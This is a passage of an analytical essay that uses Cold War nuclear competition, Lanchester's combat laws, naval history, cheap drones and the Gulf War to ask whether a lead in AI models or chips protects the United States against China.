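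A country that has tested one bomb still has to build an arsenal. James Schlesinger, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his annual report for 1974 that the United States had "a virtual nuclear monopoly" until about 1960. By his account in *Strategic Forces*, the Soviet Union did not have a substantial force that could reach America until 1966 or 1967. The Soviet Union took four years to learn how to make a bomb and another 17 to threaten the United States with large numbers of them, because it also had to build the factories, bombers and missiles.

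For most of the time that the United States was safe from a large nuclear attack, it was safe because the Soviet Union lacked hardware. A rival in AI that already has the chips can skip most of this second delay. In the earlier example, a rival with an eighth of the leader's chips could run about 560,000 copies of a model as soon as it had the model. The atomic monopoly is therefore too optimistic a guide to how long a lead in AI would limit the threat.

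### When more weapons stop mattering

A state has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Once both sides have one, neither can win a nuclear war. Many strategists concluded that further improvements on either side would then change little, and they called a force with this capability sufficient.

Extra warheads soon added little damage. In the 1960s the Pentagon estimated that 200 one-megaton warheads would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry, 400 would destroy 76 per cent and 800 would destroy 77 per cent. Schlesinger explained that planners had aimed to be able to destroy between half and three-quarters of industry partly because each extra dollar bought very little damage beyond that. In 1974 he was confident that the United States could still destroy that much after suffering a better attack than he believed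 any enemy could carry out.

Jervis made the strongest case for sufficiency. He wrote in 1988 that the important feature of nuclear weapons is "mutual kill", not "overkill". A 1972 White House memorandum had defined a sufficient force as one that would leave the United States in better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. Jervis thought this ignored the purpose of war, since it hardly matters which country would recover sooner if both would have been better off making concessions than fighting.

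Schlesinger agreed that neither side could hope to disarm the other, but he doubted that an American president would answer a Soviet attack on a few military bases by destroying Moscow, since that would mean losing New York. He wanted smaller options that an enemy would find believable. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* points out that once both sides' nuclear forces were secure, the United States could no longer rely on its own to make up for the Soviet advantage in conventional strength.

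Henry Kissinger was among those who changed their minds about the value of strategic superiority. In 1974 he asked what it was and what anyone could do with it. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and worried about Soviet superiority, according to NIPP (2024), a nuclear policy think tank.

Sufficiency counts against the idea that a lead limits the threat, because the American lead in warheads gave no protection against the Soviet weapons that would have survived an American attack. It also suggests that extra hardware may add little once a rival has enough. Huang makes this kind of argument when he claims that China already has enough compute for the feared uses of AI.

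Adding copies of an AI system probably stays useful for longer than adding nuclear warheads. A few hundred warheads are enough because each one can destroy a city and there are only so many cities. A state that adds copies of an AI hacker can attack more companies, and can attack the same companies again after they repair their systems. The returns from adding copies must fall eventually, but nobody has shown that China is near that point.

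### Big missiles and small warheads

The closest precedent for a rival that has the hardware before the technology to make full use of it is a 1970s dispute about *throw-weight*, the weight a missile can carry towards its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that aims and releases them. According to a paper P. J. Friel wrote during the arms negotiations, the main new Soviet missiles could carry 3.5 to 10 times as much as the American Minuteman.

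The United States had more accurate missiles and more warheads. In 1970 it had been the first country to deploy *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles*, or MIRVs, which let one missile send warheads to different targets. In Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, the Harvard professor Paul Doty joked that American hawks argued about throw-weight and doves about warheads.

The hawks worried that the second advantage was temporary. A huge missile with one warhead can still destroy only one missile silo. If Soviet engineers learned to fit it with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs), it could attack up to ten. A couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could then destroy most of America's land-based force, as the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* explains. At one meeting, Kissinger suggested letting the Soviet Union have more launchers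 if the United States could have more missiles with MIRVs. Schlesinger rejected this because he thought a lead in MIRVs was worth little without accuracy and throw-weight.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first treaty on strategic arms, was the most persistent of the hawks. In his 1974 article *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, he illustrated the problem with hypothetical figures. If an attacker needs 2,000 pounds of throw-weight to be almost certain of destroying a silo or other fixed target, it needs 2.4 million pounds to destroy 1,200 of them. He expected the total throw-weight of Soviet missiles to exceed 10 million pounds and perhaps reach 15 million. An attack on the 1,200 targets would leave most of that available to attack bombers and submarines or to threaten cities.

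In January 1976 Nitze turned this into a warning about the following decade. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of his biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the Soviet strike he feared, which would destroy America's land-based missiles while killing relatively few civilians. The president could respond by attacking Soviet cities with submarines and bombers, but the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. Nitze didn't expect this to happen, but he thought Soviet leaders would take more risks around the world if they knew that it could.

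Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, had already made the opposite case in "Apes on a Treadmill" (spring 1975), the article that provoked Nitze to write. Warnke compared the superpowers to two animals running side by side and getting nowhere. According to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), by his grandson, also called Paul Warnke, he thought losing a lead in numbers or technology was no cause for concern, because nuclear weapons only cancelled each other out. He wanted the United States to suspend many of its new weapons programmes and see whether the Soviet Union did the same.

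In July 1976 the two men argued about it in front of Jimmy Carter, who was then running for president. Nitze cited a calculation that, by the mid-1980s, the American forces left after a Soviet attack could kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Other advisers objected that this was a worst case and relied on doubtful assumptions about Soviet shelters and American targeting.

Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that a military advantage no longer guarantees victory when each side can still destroy the other's cities after being attacked. If that is right, throw-weight (the payload a side's missiles can carry) is worth little unless those missiles can also destroy the rival's submarines and bombers.

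### What happened to the Soviet missiles

Nitze was right that the Soviet Union would turn its throw-weight into warheads. It deployed its first missile with MIRVs in 1974, four years after the United States. By 1978 or 1979 it had almost 500 such missiles with more than 3,000 warheads, compared with about 2,200 on American land-based missiles. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, later said in an interview for the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the Soviet Union led in these warheads by about 6,000 to 2,000. The United States still had more strategic warheads in total because it kept so many on submarines.

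But Nitze's scenario also required accurate missiles, which the Soviet Union took much longer to achieve. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Soviet leadership on the defence industry. American intelligence thought the improved Soviet missiles of about 1980 typically missed by 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet tests showed about 400 metres. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles accurate to 220 metres until 1988.

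In 1981 American intelligence estimated that Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that the missiles barely reached this level in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The true figures may have been even lower, because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and a real attack would have covered 8,000 or 9,000.

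The Americans misread Soviet plans as well. In 1981 and 1982 they predicted about 10,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by 1988, while the Soviet Union planned to stop at 6,200 to 6,500. Podvig found that the Soviet Union put much more effort into helping its missiles survive an attack than into making them accurate enough for a first strike. For example, it developed guided warheads in the late 1970s but didn't deploy them. Fear of the "window of vulnerability" helped justify a large American build-up, which included the MX and Trident II missiles and the missile defence programme of the 1980s.

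This history supports the view that a rival's hardware becomes more dangerous once the rival has the technology to use it. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based warheads within about three years of deploying its first MIRVs, although it had to build new missiles and refit silos. An AI lab can run a better model by loading the new weights onto chips it already has, so the change could take days instead of years.

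Nuclear arms competition also shows how a government can overestimate the threat from hardware. American analysts could count Soviet silos by satellite, but they had to guess how accurately the missiles would land, and they overestimated it. China's chips are harder to count than silos, and it is even harder to judge from outside how well Chinese organisations can use them. Someone who assumes that a million chips will immediately become a million capable hackers may be making the same mistake.

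### Why accuracy matters more than size

Accuracy mattered so much because of how explosions weaken with distance. A silo can withstand a nuclear explosion unless the warhead lands within some distance *R*, which grows with the cube root of the explosive yield *Y*. An eightfold rise in yield therefore only doubles *R*. Let *m* be the warhead's typical miss distance, meaning that half of all warheads land closer to the target than *m*. If misses are equally likely in every direction, the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo is

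*P* = 1 − 0.5^(*R*²/*m*²).

Because *R* is proportional to *Y*^(1/3), the exponent is proportional to *Y*^(2/3)/*m*². Halving the miss distance therefore quadruples the exponent. Getting the same increase from a bigger bomb requires eight times the yield.

Suppose a half-megaton warhead destroys a silo when it lands within 300 metres, which is roughly realistic for the silos of the time.

| Yield (megatons) | Typical miss distance | One warhead destroys the silo | At least one of two does |
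|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 m | 22% | 39% |
| 4 | 500 m | 63% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 370 m | 37% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 250 m | 63% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 125 m | 98% | over 99.9% |

The 370-metre row is close to the actual accuracy of Soviet missiles around 1980, and the 250-metre row is close to what American intelligence thought it was. That 120-metre error was enough to make a poor first-strike force look frightening.

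The formula also explains why MIRVs were so valuable to a country with large missiles. The biggest Soviet missile could carry a single 20-megaton warhead or ten warheads of half a megaton. Together, the ten have only a quarter of the single warhead's yield. But the area in which an explosion destroys silos grows with *Y*^(2/3), so they cover about 85 per cent as much area, and they can attack ten targets.

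An attacker can also make up for poor accuracy with numbers, just as a weaker AI model can make up for a low success rate with repeated attempts. On these assumptions, 16 warheads that typically miss by 500 metres have the same chance of destroying a silo as one that typically misses by 125 metres. In reality the 16 would do worse. Leitenberg (2026), a study of American plans to attack nuclear forces, includes among the obstacles unreliable missiles and "fratricide", in which the explosion of one warhead destroys others that arrive after it.

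Accuracy doesn't matter much against a city, because a warhead that misses by 500 metres does about as much damage as one that hits. Likewise, a better AI model is less of an advantage against badly protected computer networks.

### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

An arsenal is sufficient only as long as enough of its weapons can survive an attack. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that their survival is becoming less certain. States protect their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. More accurate missiles make hardening less useful, and better sensors make hiding more difficult. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy other countries' nuclear forces and shouldn't reduce its own arsenal.

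If they are right, a lead in quality can eventually matter even against a rival with a large arsenal. According to a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for security scholars, the United States never fully accepted that it had to remain vulnerable, and spent enormous sums on accuracy, stealth and sensors to get such a lead. But the lead may not last, since the technology behind accurate missiles is widely available. Lieber and Press say in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* that Russia, China and Pakistan could all obtain it.

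AI could speed this up by combining data from many sensors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find every mobile launcher on land, or make the oceans "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. It might also help build a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. They distinguish these breakthroughs from a weaker kind of dominance, in which AI-enabled hackers or drones could defeat a rival in most conflicts without threatening its nuclear weapons. They offer these as possibilities and don't show that AI can achieve them.

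One surviving missile could destroy a city, so the leader would need to be extremely reliable at finding and destroying the rival's launchers. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers, and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability, that chance is still only 37 per cent. The leader needs 99.9 per cent reliability to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, and it would have to rely on a system that it had never tested in a real attack.

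The rival can also respond by adding launchers or decoys, or by preparing to fire before the attack arrives. Preparing to fire early would make a mistaken launch more likely, so an American advantage could endanger Americans too. Nitze predicted in 1974 that submarines would become vulnerable "in time", like any other system, unless navies kept finding new ways to protect them. More than 50 years later, they are still the hardest nuclear weapons to find. AI may change that, but there is little evidence so far that it has.

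### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Some people compare AI chips to the material used to make nuclear weapons. In his interview with Huang, Patel used this comparison to argue that being ahead is no reason to supply a rival. He said that enriched uranium, like AI, has good and bad uses, and that the United States has more nuclear weapons than anybody else but still doesn't want to export it to other countries.

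Patel also quoted Amodei, who had likened chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called such comparisons "lunacy" and the uranium comparison "lousy". He said that a chip isn't uranium and that China can make its own chips.

China's ability to make its own chips doesn't show that the comparison is wrong, since China can enrich its own uranium too. That ability would matter if China could easily replace the chips that America refuses to sell, but Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. Huang's argument that chips are ordinary commercial products is stronger. Patel conceded part of this when he said that AI computing power isn't a nuclear weapon but "enables a weapon of a kind".

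Hendrycks and colleagues make the most detailed case for treating chips like enriched uranium. They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of nuclear material affects the size of an explosion. They want governments to license sales of advanced chips, track every chip, and inspect the sites where the chips are supposed to be.

They mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They mention smuggling to China, but against a great power they rely mostly on competition and deterrence, including the threat of sabotage. Their argument therefore gives only limited support to the view that the United States shouldn't sell chips to China, since China has millions of chips and is in a very different position from a terrorist group with none.

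The comparison works well in some respects and badly in others:

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment or material | 1 to 3 companies at many steps of production |
| Counting | Inspectors can weigh it | Inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers |
| Ordinary uses | Mainly reactor fuel, which needs much less enrichment than a bomb | Almost any kind of AI, often on the same chips |
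| Amount needed for a weapon | Inspectors use 25 kg of uranium-235 as a guide | No agreed amount |
| Benefit of having more | Small until there is enough for a bomb | Some benefit from almost every extra chip |
| Useful life | Practically unlimited | A few years before newer chips are much better |
| Use from another country | Impossible without moving it | Possible over the internet |

The supply figures come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield thinks chips are suitable for international controls because they are scarce, physical and easy to count. Controls on chips could even be stricter than controls on uranium in one way, because manufacturers can build chips that report their location or stop working if moved to a forbidden country. But chips are harder to count in practice, as the wide range of estimates for smuggled chips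 shows.

The ordinary uses of chips are a bigger problem. Countries sell each other enriched uranium as reactor fuel, but usually less than five per cent of that uranium is the kind a bomb needs, compared with about 90 per cent in a typical weapon. Inspectors can measure the difference. But the same chip can help design a medicine or run a hacking model, and an inspector can't tell which it is being used for by examining it.

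Agreeing on how much compute is dangerous is harder still. Governments have used 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a threshold for extra checks on AI models. Belfield explains that this threshold should rise over time, so that it covers only the few models at the frontier. But the compute needed to reach any particular dangerous capability falls over time. If it falls as fast as AI prices have, a task that needs a million chips today will need only about 77,000 a year from now. A limit that rises with the frontier would therefore allow rivals more and more of the dangerous capabilities that earlier frontier models had. Lowering the limit to prevent this would soon make it cover much of the ordinary economy.

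Throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry, is a better comparison for compute. Large rockets can launch satellites as well as warheads, extra lifting capacity is nearly always useful, and a rocket's danger depends on what engineers have learned to put on it. In 1974 Nitze wanted both sides to limit the total throw-weight of their missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), at a level low enough to delay the point at which missile silos became vulnerable. The SALT II treaty left most of the Soviet advantage in throw-weight in place. A similar limit for AI would apply to a country's total compute instead of its best model. Export controls are meant to limit China's total compute, but China hasn't agreed to them and they set no specific cap.

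## What conventional arms competition shows

A few hundred nuclear warheads can do nearly as much damage as a few thousand, but a commander can almost always use more tanks, ships and aircraft. Conventional war is therefore better evidence of how far numbers can make up for worse technology. An old formula estimates how much larger a force must be to offset a given technological disadvantage.

### Lanchester's laws

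Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the formula during the First World War. Imagine a battle between *R* red units and *G* green ones in which every unit can aim at any enemy. Each red unit destroys *r* green units an hour, and each green unit destroys *g* red ones. The two forces then shrink at the rates

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves *rR* d*R* = *gG* d*G*. Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

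*rR*² − *gG*²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, *R* can never fall to zero, so only green can lose all its units. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, concludes that a side's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers count twice because a larger force destroys the enemy faster and also takes longer to destroy. A side that faces three times its own number needs weapons nine times as effective to fight to a draw.

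Lanchester thought that ancient hand-to-hand combat followed a different rule. If each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time, the extra men in the larger army have to wait their turn. Artillery that fires blindly into an area follows the same rule, because a larger force gives it more to hit. In both cases, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, rather than by the square of numbers, so a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons only three times as effective to match its opponent.

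Suppose 100 advanced units, each five times as effective as an enemy unit, fight 300 of them to the end:

| How they fight | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire, everyone at once | The 300 | 200 |
| One against one, or unaimed fire | The 100 | 40 |
| Aimed fire, against three groups of 100 in turn | The 100 | 63 |

A force with the same weapons can win or lose depending on whether the larger side can use all its units together. MacKay adds that a small, technically superior force may fight under the linear law even with aimed fire, at least early in the battle, because it finds targets easily while the larger side struggles to use its numerical advantage.

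The Strategist's *Geek of the week* applies the square law to a RAND simulation of an air war over Taiwan. The American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as the Chinese ones, but China won many of the simulations. It flew about 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day, largely because its missile attacks on enemy air bases kept many of the better aircraft on the ground. The square law squares that numerical advantage to almost 14, which outweighs the 4.7-fold advantage in effectiveness, whereas under the linear law it would stay at 3.7 and the better aircraft would have won.

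### Do real battles follow the equations?

Lanchester's equations of combat attrition mostly do not fit land battles. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) reported that they held for the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. But that battle was unusually simple, with no reinforcements for the defenders, and *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes the result as a reasonable fit to American casualties, which are only one side's losses.

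Christopher Lawrence lists nine later tests in The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), and none of them established the square law. He also says that no test against real data has ever supported the equations on land. Engel's did, although the later tests used much more detailed records. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) compared several versions of the equations with daily data from these two huge Second World War battles. None of the basic laws fitted well, and none was consistently better than the others.

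Lanchester's equations fit poorly partly because most of an army isn't fighting at any one time. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) counted only the units in combat, which improved the fit considerably, and the linear law fitted best. MacKay also cites an analysis of many battles that implies an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2. With that exponent, a side facing three times its number would need weapons only about twice as effective. The evidence is too poor to settle on any exponent, but it doesn't support the idea that fighting strength in land warfare grows with the square of numbers.

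The square law assumes that a defeated unit stops fighting, and this is the assumption that fits AI least well. If a copy of a model fails to break into a network, its operator can start another on the same chips, so defeating a copy does not reduce the attacker's strength. Twice as many copies then make about twice as many attacks, as in the linear law. The square law would fit better if each side's AI could destroy or disable the hardware that the other side's AI runs on, for example if drones shot down drones or hackers shut down the data centres that were attacking them.

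Below a capability threshold, a model's effectiveness is zero, so under either law its strength is zero too.

The United States has better models and more compute than China, so it has the advantage under both laws in a direct contest. The square law would worry Americans mainly if a rival had more chips. But attackers choose where to fight. Most American copies are doing commercial work, and a rival with a sixth of the compute could still send more copies against one power company than are defending it. In the example, the 100 advanced units won only because they could fight the enemy one group at a time.

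### Do bigger fleets win?

Lanchester's assumptions are more plausible at sea, where there is less terrain to hide in and ships can concentrate. Tangredi (2023), a retired US Navy captain, examined 28 wars in which naval combat mattered. He reports in *Bigger Fleets Win* that the larger fleet won 25 of them and that smaller fleets with superior technology won the other three. The Byzantines held off various enemies with Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, until the Arabs learned to make an equivalent in about the year 1000. The Portuguese won in the Indian Ocean between 1500 and 1580, and European powers defeated China between about 1840 and 1900.

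The count of 25 wins for the larger fleet is probably too high, because it seems to include wars in which the fleets were about equal. Tangredi writes that better strategy or training decided those wars.

Tangredi's way of counting wars also makes technology look weaker. The conflicts between European powers and China span 60 years, and the Byzantine case covers several centuries and four groups of enemies, but he counts each as one. If he had counted the wars separately, smaller fleets with better technology would have had more victories.

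It would also help to know how often the smaller fleet had better technology. If the larger fleet was usually at least as advanced, its victories are weak evidence that numbers beat quality. Wealth also complicates the comparison, since a rich country can afford more ships, better ships and replacements for those it loses. During the Second World War, Japan built 18 aircraft carriers of all kinds and the United States built 144, a difference that almost no technical advantage could have offset.

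Tangredi's explanation, which is more useful than his count, is that the larger force usually wins because technological advantages don't last. Japan entered the Second World War with a better torpedo than the United States had and an excellent fighter, the Zero. The United States soon found countermeasures or built its own versions, and by the end of the war Japan was behind in naval technology too. American industrial output helped to produce a technical lead, as the third view of AI chips predicts.

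The American lead in AI models, at six or seven months, is short even by these standards. But Tangredi's argument favours the side with more hardware, which in AI is the United States. China has the larger navy, and he cites projections of 460 Chinese ships and perhaps as few as 260 American ones by 2030. American AI labs therefore don't have to hope that quality can beat numbers, as the US Navy does.

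### Weapons that are both cheap and accurate

For most of the last century, only expensive weapons were reliably accurate. Fewer than a fifth of the bombs dropped in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the term *precise mass* for accurate weapons that are cheap enough for armies to use in large numbers. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) attributes these weapons to better manufacturing, commercial satellites, AI, and the spread of knowledge about guidance.

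Ukraine is the main example. By late 2024, it could make four million drones a year and was reportedly losing 10,000 a month. These figures are hard to reconcile, since losses at that rate would use up only three per cent of the capacity, so neither is a reliable count of the drones in use. Even so, both are larger than the entire US military fleet at the time, which had fewer than 5,000 aircraft of all kinds.

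Cheap weapons can also exhaust a richer defender. Suppose an attack drone costs $30,000, one in ten reaches its target, and the defender shoots down the other nine with one $1 million missile each. The attacker pays $300,000 for each hit, while the defender spends $9 million. Horowitz and Schwartz make this point about the Shahed, an Iranian drone that Russia has used in the thousands against Ukraine. They think Russia can afford to keep launching them even if only 10 or 20 per cent get through.

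The United States faced this problem itself in the 2026 war with Iran. *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that the US Navy used several years' worth of Tomahawk cruise missiles. American forces also used their own copy of Iran's Shahed drone, which Horowitz calls the United States' first precise-mass system. American intelligence had judged in 2019 that Iran had no modern air force, yet the most advanced military in the world copied one of its weapons.

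The drone war in Ukraine is the best conventional evidence that large numbers of weapons can be dangerous even when they are behind the technological frontier, but the drones had to become accurate first. Millions of unguided drones would have achieved much less. Ukraine also has the smaller army and uses drones partly to make up for that, so the war doesn't simply show the larger side winning through numbers.

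Horowitz doesn't think cheap weapons make expensive ones obsolete. Submarines and stealth aircraft can survive because the enemy can't find them, and he wants the United States to have both cheap and expensive weapons. Defenders may also find cheaper ways to respond. In the 19th century, France hoped that swarms of small torpedo boats could defeat Britain's superior battleships, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy*. Britain responded with destroyers, small fast warships built to hunt the boats.

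Defending software can cost much less than defending against air attacks. An interceptor missile stops one drone, but a single repair to a program can protect everyone who installs it, no matter how many copies of an AI are attacking. The economics of precise mass therefore apply best to networks whose owners don't install repairs.

### When better technology offset larger numbers

In the early Cold War, the United States used nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. From the late 1970s it tried to do the same with conventional weapons, in what strategists call the *second offset*. The plan was to find Soviet forces far behind the front with aircraft and satellites, and hit them with accurate missiles and bombs before they could join the battle. Soviet numbers would then matter less, because many of the tanks would never arrive. (A third offset strategy, which the Pentagon announced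 in 2014, relied partly on robotics and AI.)

Horowitz and Schwartz compared countries' capabilities in eight areas, including satellites, submarines and guided munitions, and found that the United States has had a large lead since at least the late 1980s. They argue that others took so long to catch up because precision strike needs sensors, launchers and munitions that all work together, most of the parts were expensive, and the people using them needed a lot of training. An AI model is much easier to copy than a system like that, especially once a lab has published the model's weights.

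A technological lead can keep rivals from competing directly but encourage them to compete in other ways. A statistical analysis suggests that the American lead discouraged some countries from direct competition. Iran, for example, couldn't match American technology, so it chose other ways to fight. Some of the cheap weapons that now trouble the United States resulted from that choice.

The second offset got its first big test in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. It was never used against the army it was meant to counter.

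### What the Gulf War proved

In the 1991 Gulf War, the Coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, fewer than one in 3,000. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that even the closest published forecast of casualties was three times too high, and that most were more than ten times too high. Many people concluded that technology had transformed warfare.

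Stephen Biddle, a political scientist now at Columbia University, argues that American technology achieved so much in the 1991 Gulf War only because the Iraqis made so many mistakes. He points out that the US Marines, whose tanks were from the 1960s, lost fewer than the army did with its modern M1A1s. At an American training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated older Soviet T-72s. Neither should have happened if the M1A1 explained the result of the war.

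But Iraqi incompetence alone doesn't explain the low losses either. Israel in 1967 and Britain in 1941 also fought much less skilled armies, but lost at least ten times as large a share of their soldiers. Biddle argues that modern weapons make mistakes far deadlier. Iraqi crews put their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which American gunners could see from thousands of metres away and shoot straight through. Digging the tanks properly into the ground would have hidden them from the gunners and protected them from shells.

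He tested the argument with a simulation of one battle, 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed an Iraqi brigade. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles. The researchers changed the two sides' skill and technology and ran the battle again:

| Iraqi mistakes | American force | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
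| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | about 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Full technology, but a disorderly advance | more than 25 |

With the same technology, American losses ranged from two vehicles to almost 50. Correcting only one of the two Iraqi mistakes made little difference, because the Americans could still exploit the other. A defender facing better technology therefore has to do nearly everything right, and the attacker has to be skilled enough to exploit the mistakes the defender makes.

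This result comes from a simulation whose "error-free" defenders were as skilled as American troops, and few armies are that skilled. Other analysts also disagreed with Biddle's conclusion. Daryl Press thought that the Coalition's technology and its skill were each enough to produce a lopsided victory. In Biddle (1997), *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle replies that he was explaining the extraordinarily low losses, and that nobody was surprised the Coalition won. That is fair, but it means a large lead may still be enough to win a war, even if it isn't enough to win with such low losses. The Coalition also had more troops than Iraq, so the war as a whole wasn't a case of quality defeating larger numbers, though the battle of 73 Easting was.

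Two naval battles support Biddle's argument without relying on a simulation. At Savo Island in August 1942, 17 Allied warships, 15 of them with radar, met eight Japanese ships that had none. The Allies lost four heavy cruisers and more than 1,000 sailors, and Japan lost no ships. The Allied crews were exhausted, their commander had left without telling most of his captains, and one captain ordered his ship to stop firing because he couldn't tell who was shooting at him.

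At Savo Island, the Allies had better sensors and more ships than the Japanese but still lost. Fifteen months later, at Cape St. George, five American ships with the same kind of radar sank three of five Japanese ships and lost none. Severini and Biddle (2026), in *The Limits of Naval Technology Alone*, attribute the improvement to better training and the Combat Information Center, a room on each ship where the crew combined radar, radio and sonar reports into one picture for the captain. Comparing rivals' chip counts and benchmark scores could be misleading in the same way, because it leaves out how well each side uses its AI.

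If Biddle is right, a lead in AI gives little protection to a country whose networks are badly run, just as radar didn't protect the Allies at Savo Island.

### When a leader makes its own fleet obsolete

In 1906, Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. Its steam turbines also made it about three knots faster than earlier battleships, which had little chance against it. Britain had roughly twice as many of those older ships as Germany, but that advantage now mattered much less, and Britain led by only one ship in the new class.

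Germany completed its first dreadnoughts in 1909. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about 20 dreadnought battleships in service and Germany had about 13. Britain's advantage had shrunk from about 2:1 to about 3:2, and keeping even that lead had required heavy spending on new ships. But Britain couldn't have protected the value of its old fleet by delaying its own dreadnoughts, because the United States and Japan were already working on similar designs.

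New AI chips reduce the value of older ones too, and the United States owns far more old chips than China does. Nvidia's 72-chip racks have made older eight-chip servers less useful to both countries. Existing stocks of chips also matter less because new chips arrive quickly. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips it has today will provide only 16 per cent of its total in two years.

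A fresh start helps a rival only if it can get the new hardware. Suppose the leader has six times as many chips as the rival, and a new generation makes all of them useless for frontier training. If the leader then gets three new chips for every one the rival gets, the leader's advantage is halved. If the rival gets none, it can't train frontier models, however many old chips it has. Germany had the shipyards to build dreadnoughts within three years, but China can't yet make chips like Nvidia's newest in large numbers.

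Old chips also stay more useful than old battleships did, because three older chips can often do the work of one new one, while three slow battleships couldn't catch a fast one. Old battleships were still dangerous to weaker targets, though. In 1915, Britain sent mostly pre-dreadnoughts to bombard the Turkish forts at the Dardanelles and kept nearly all its dreadnoughts in the North Sea to face Germany.

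Selling a rival older chips while withholding the newest ones does more to protect the leader's position at the frontier than to protect everyone else. Chips too old to train the next model can still run existing models that are capable of attacking a hospital, and they can run more copies as models become more efficient.

### Which cases resemble AI?

The cases support different positions because the leads were of different kinds:

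| Case | The technical lead | How long it lasted | Could the side with more hardware use it? | How much depended on skill | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Useful but not decisive | Part of the war | Yes, American industry replaced losses and improved designs | A lot in single battles, less in the whole war | Volume becomes frontier capability |
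| *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Decisive against older battleships | Three years | No, the older ships were too weak and slow | Little | Staying ahead counts, if the leader keeps building |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Decisive against exposed targets | Decades | Iraq's tanks were easy targets | A great deal | Staying ahead counts, if the leader is skilled |
| Cheap drones in the 2020s | Large, but costly to use against drones | Decades, until accuracy became cheap | Yes, attackers could afford to lose most of them | Some | Volume is dangerous behind the frontier |

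Better technology made up for smaller numbers most reliably when rivals needed decades to copy it, as with precision strike and Greek fire. The American lead in AI models is much shorter. If China had more compute than the United States, the naval record would be a reason to expect the American advantage to disappear. But China has several times less compute, which puts it in a worse position than almost any of the winning navies Tangredi studied.

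But these lessons are mostly about who wins a war, and a rival can do great harm without winning one. In the Lanchester example where the 100 advanced units lost, they still destroyed 100 of their 300 opponents. The Houthis in Yemen have worse technology and far less hardware than the United States, yet their attacks on ships in the Red Sea have cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. China is also behind the United States in both AI technology and AI hardware, though by much less.
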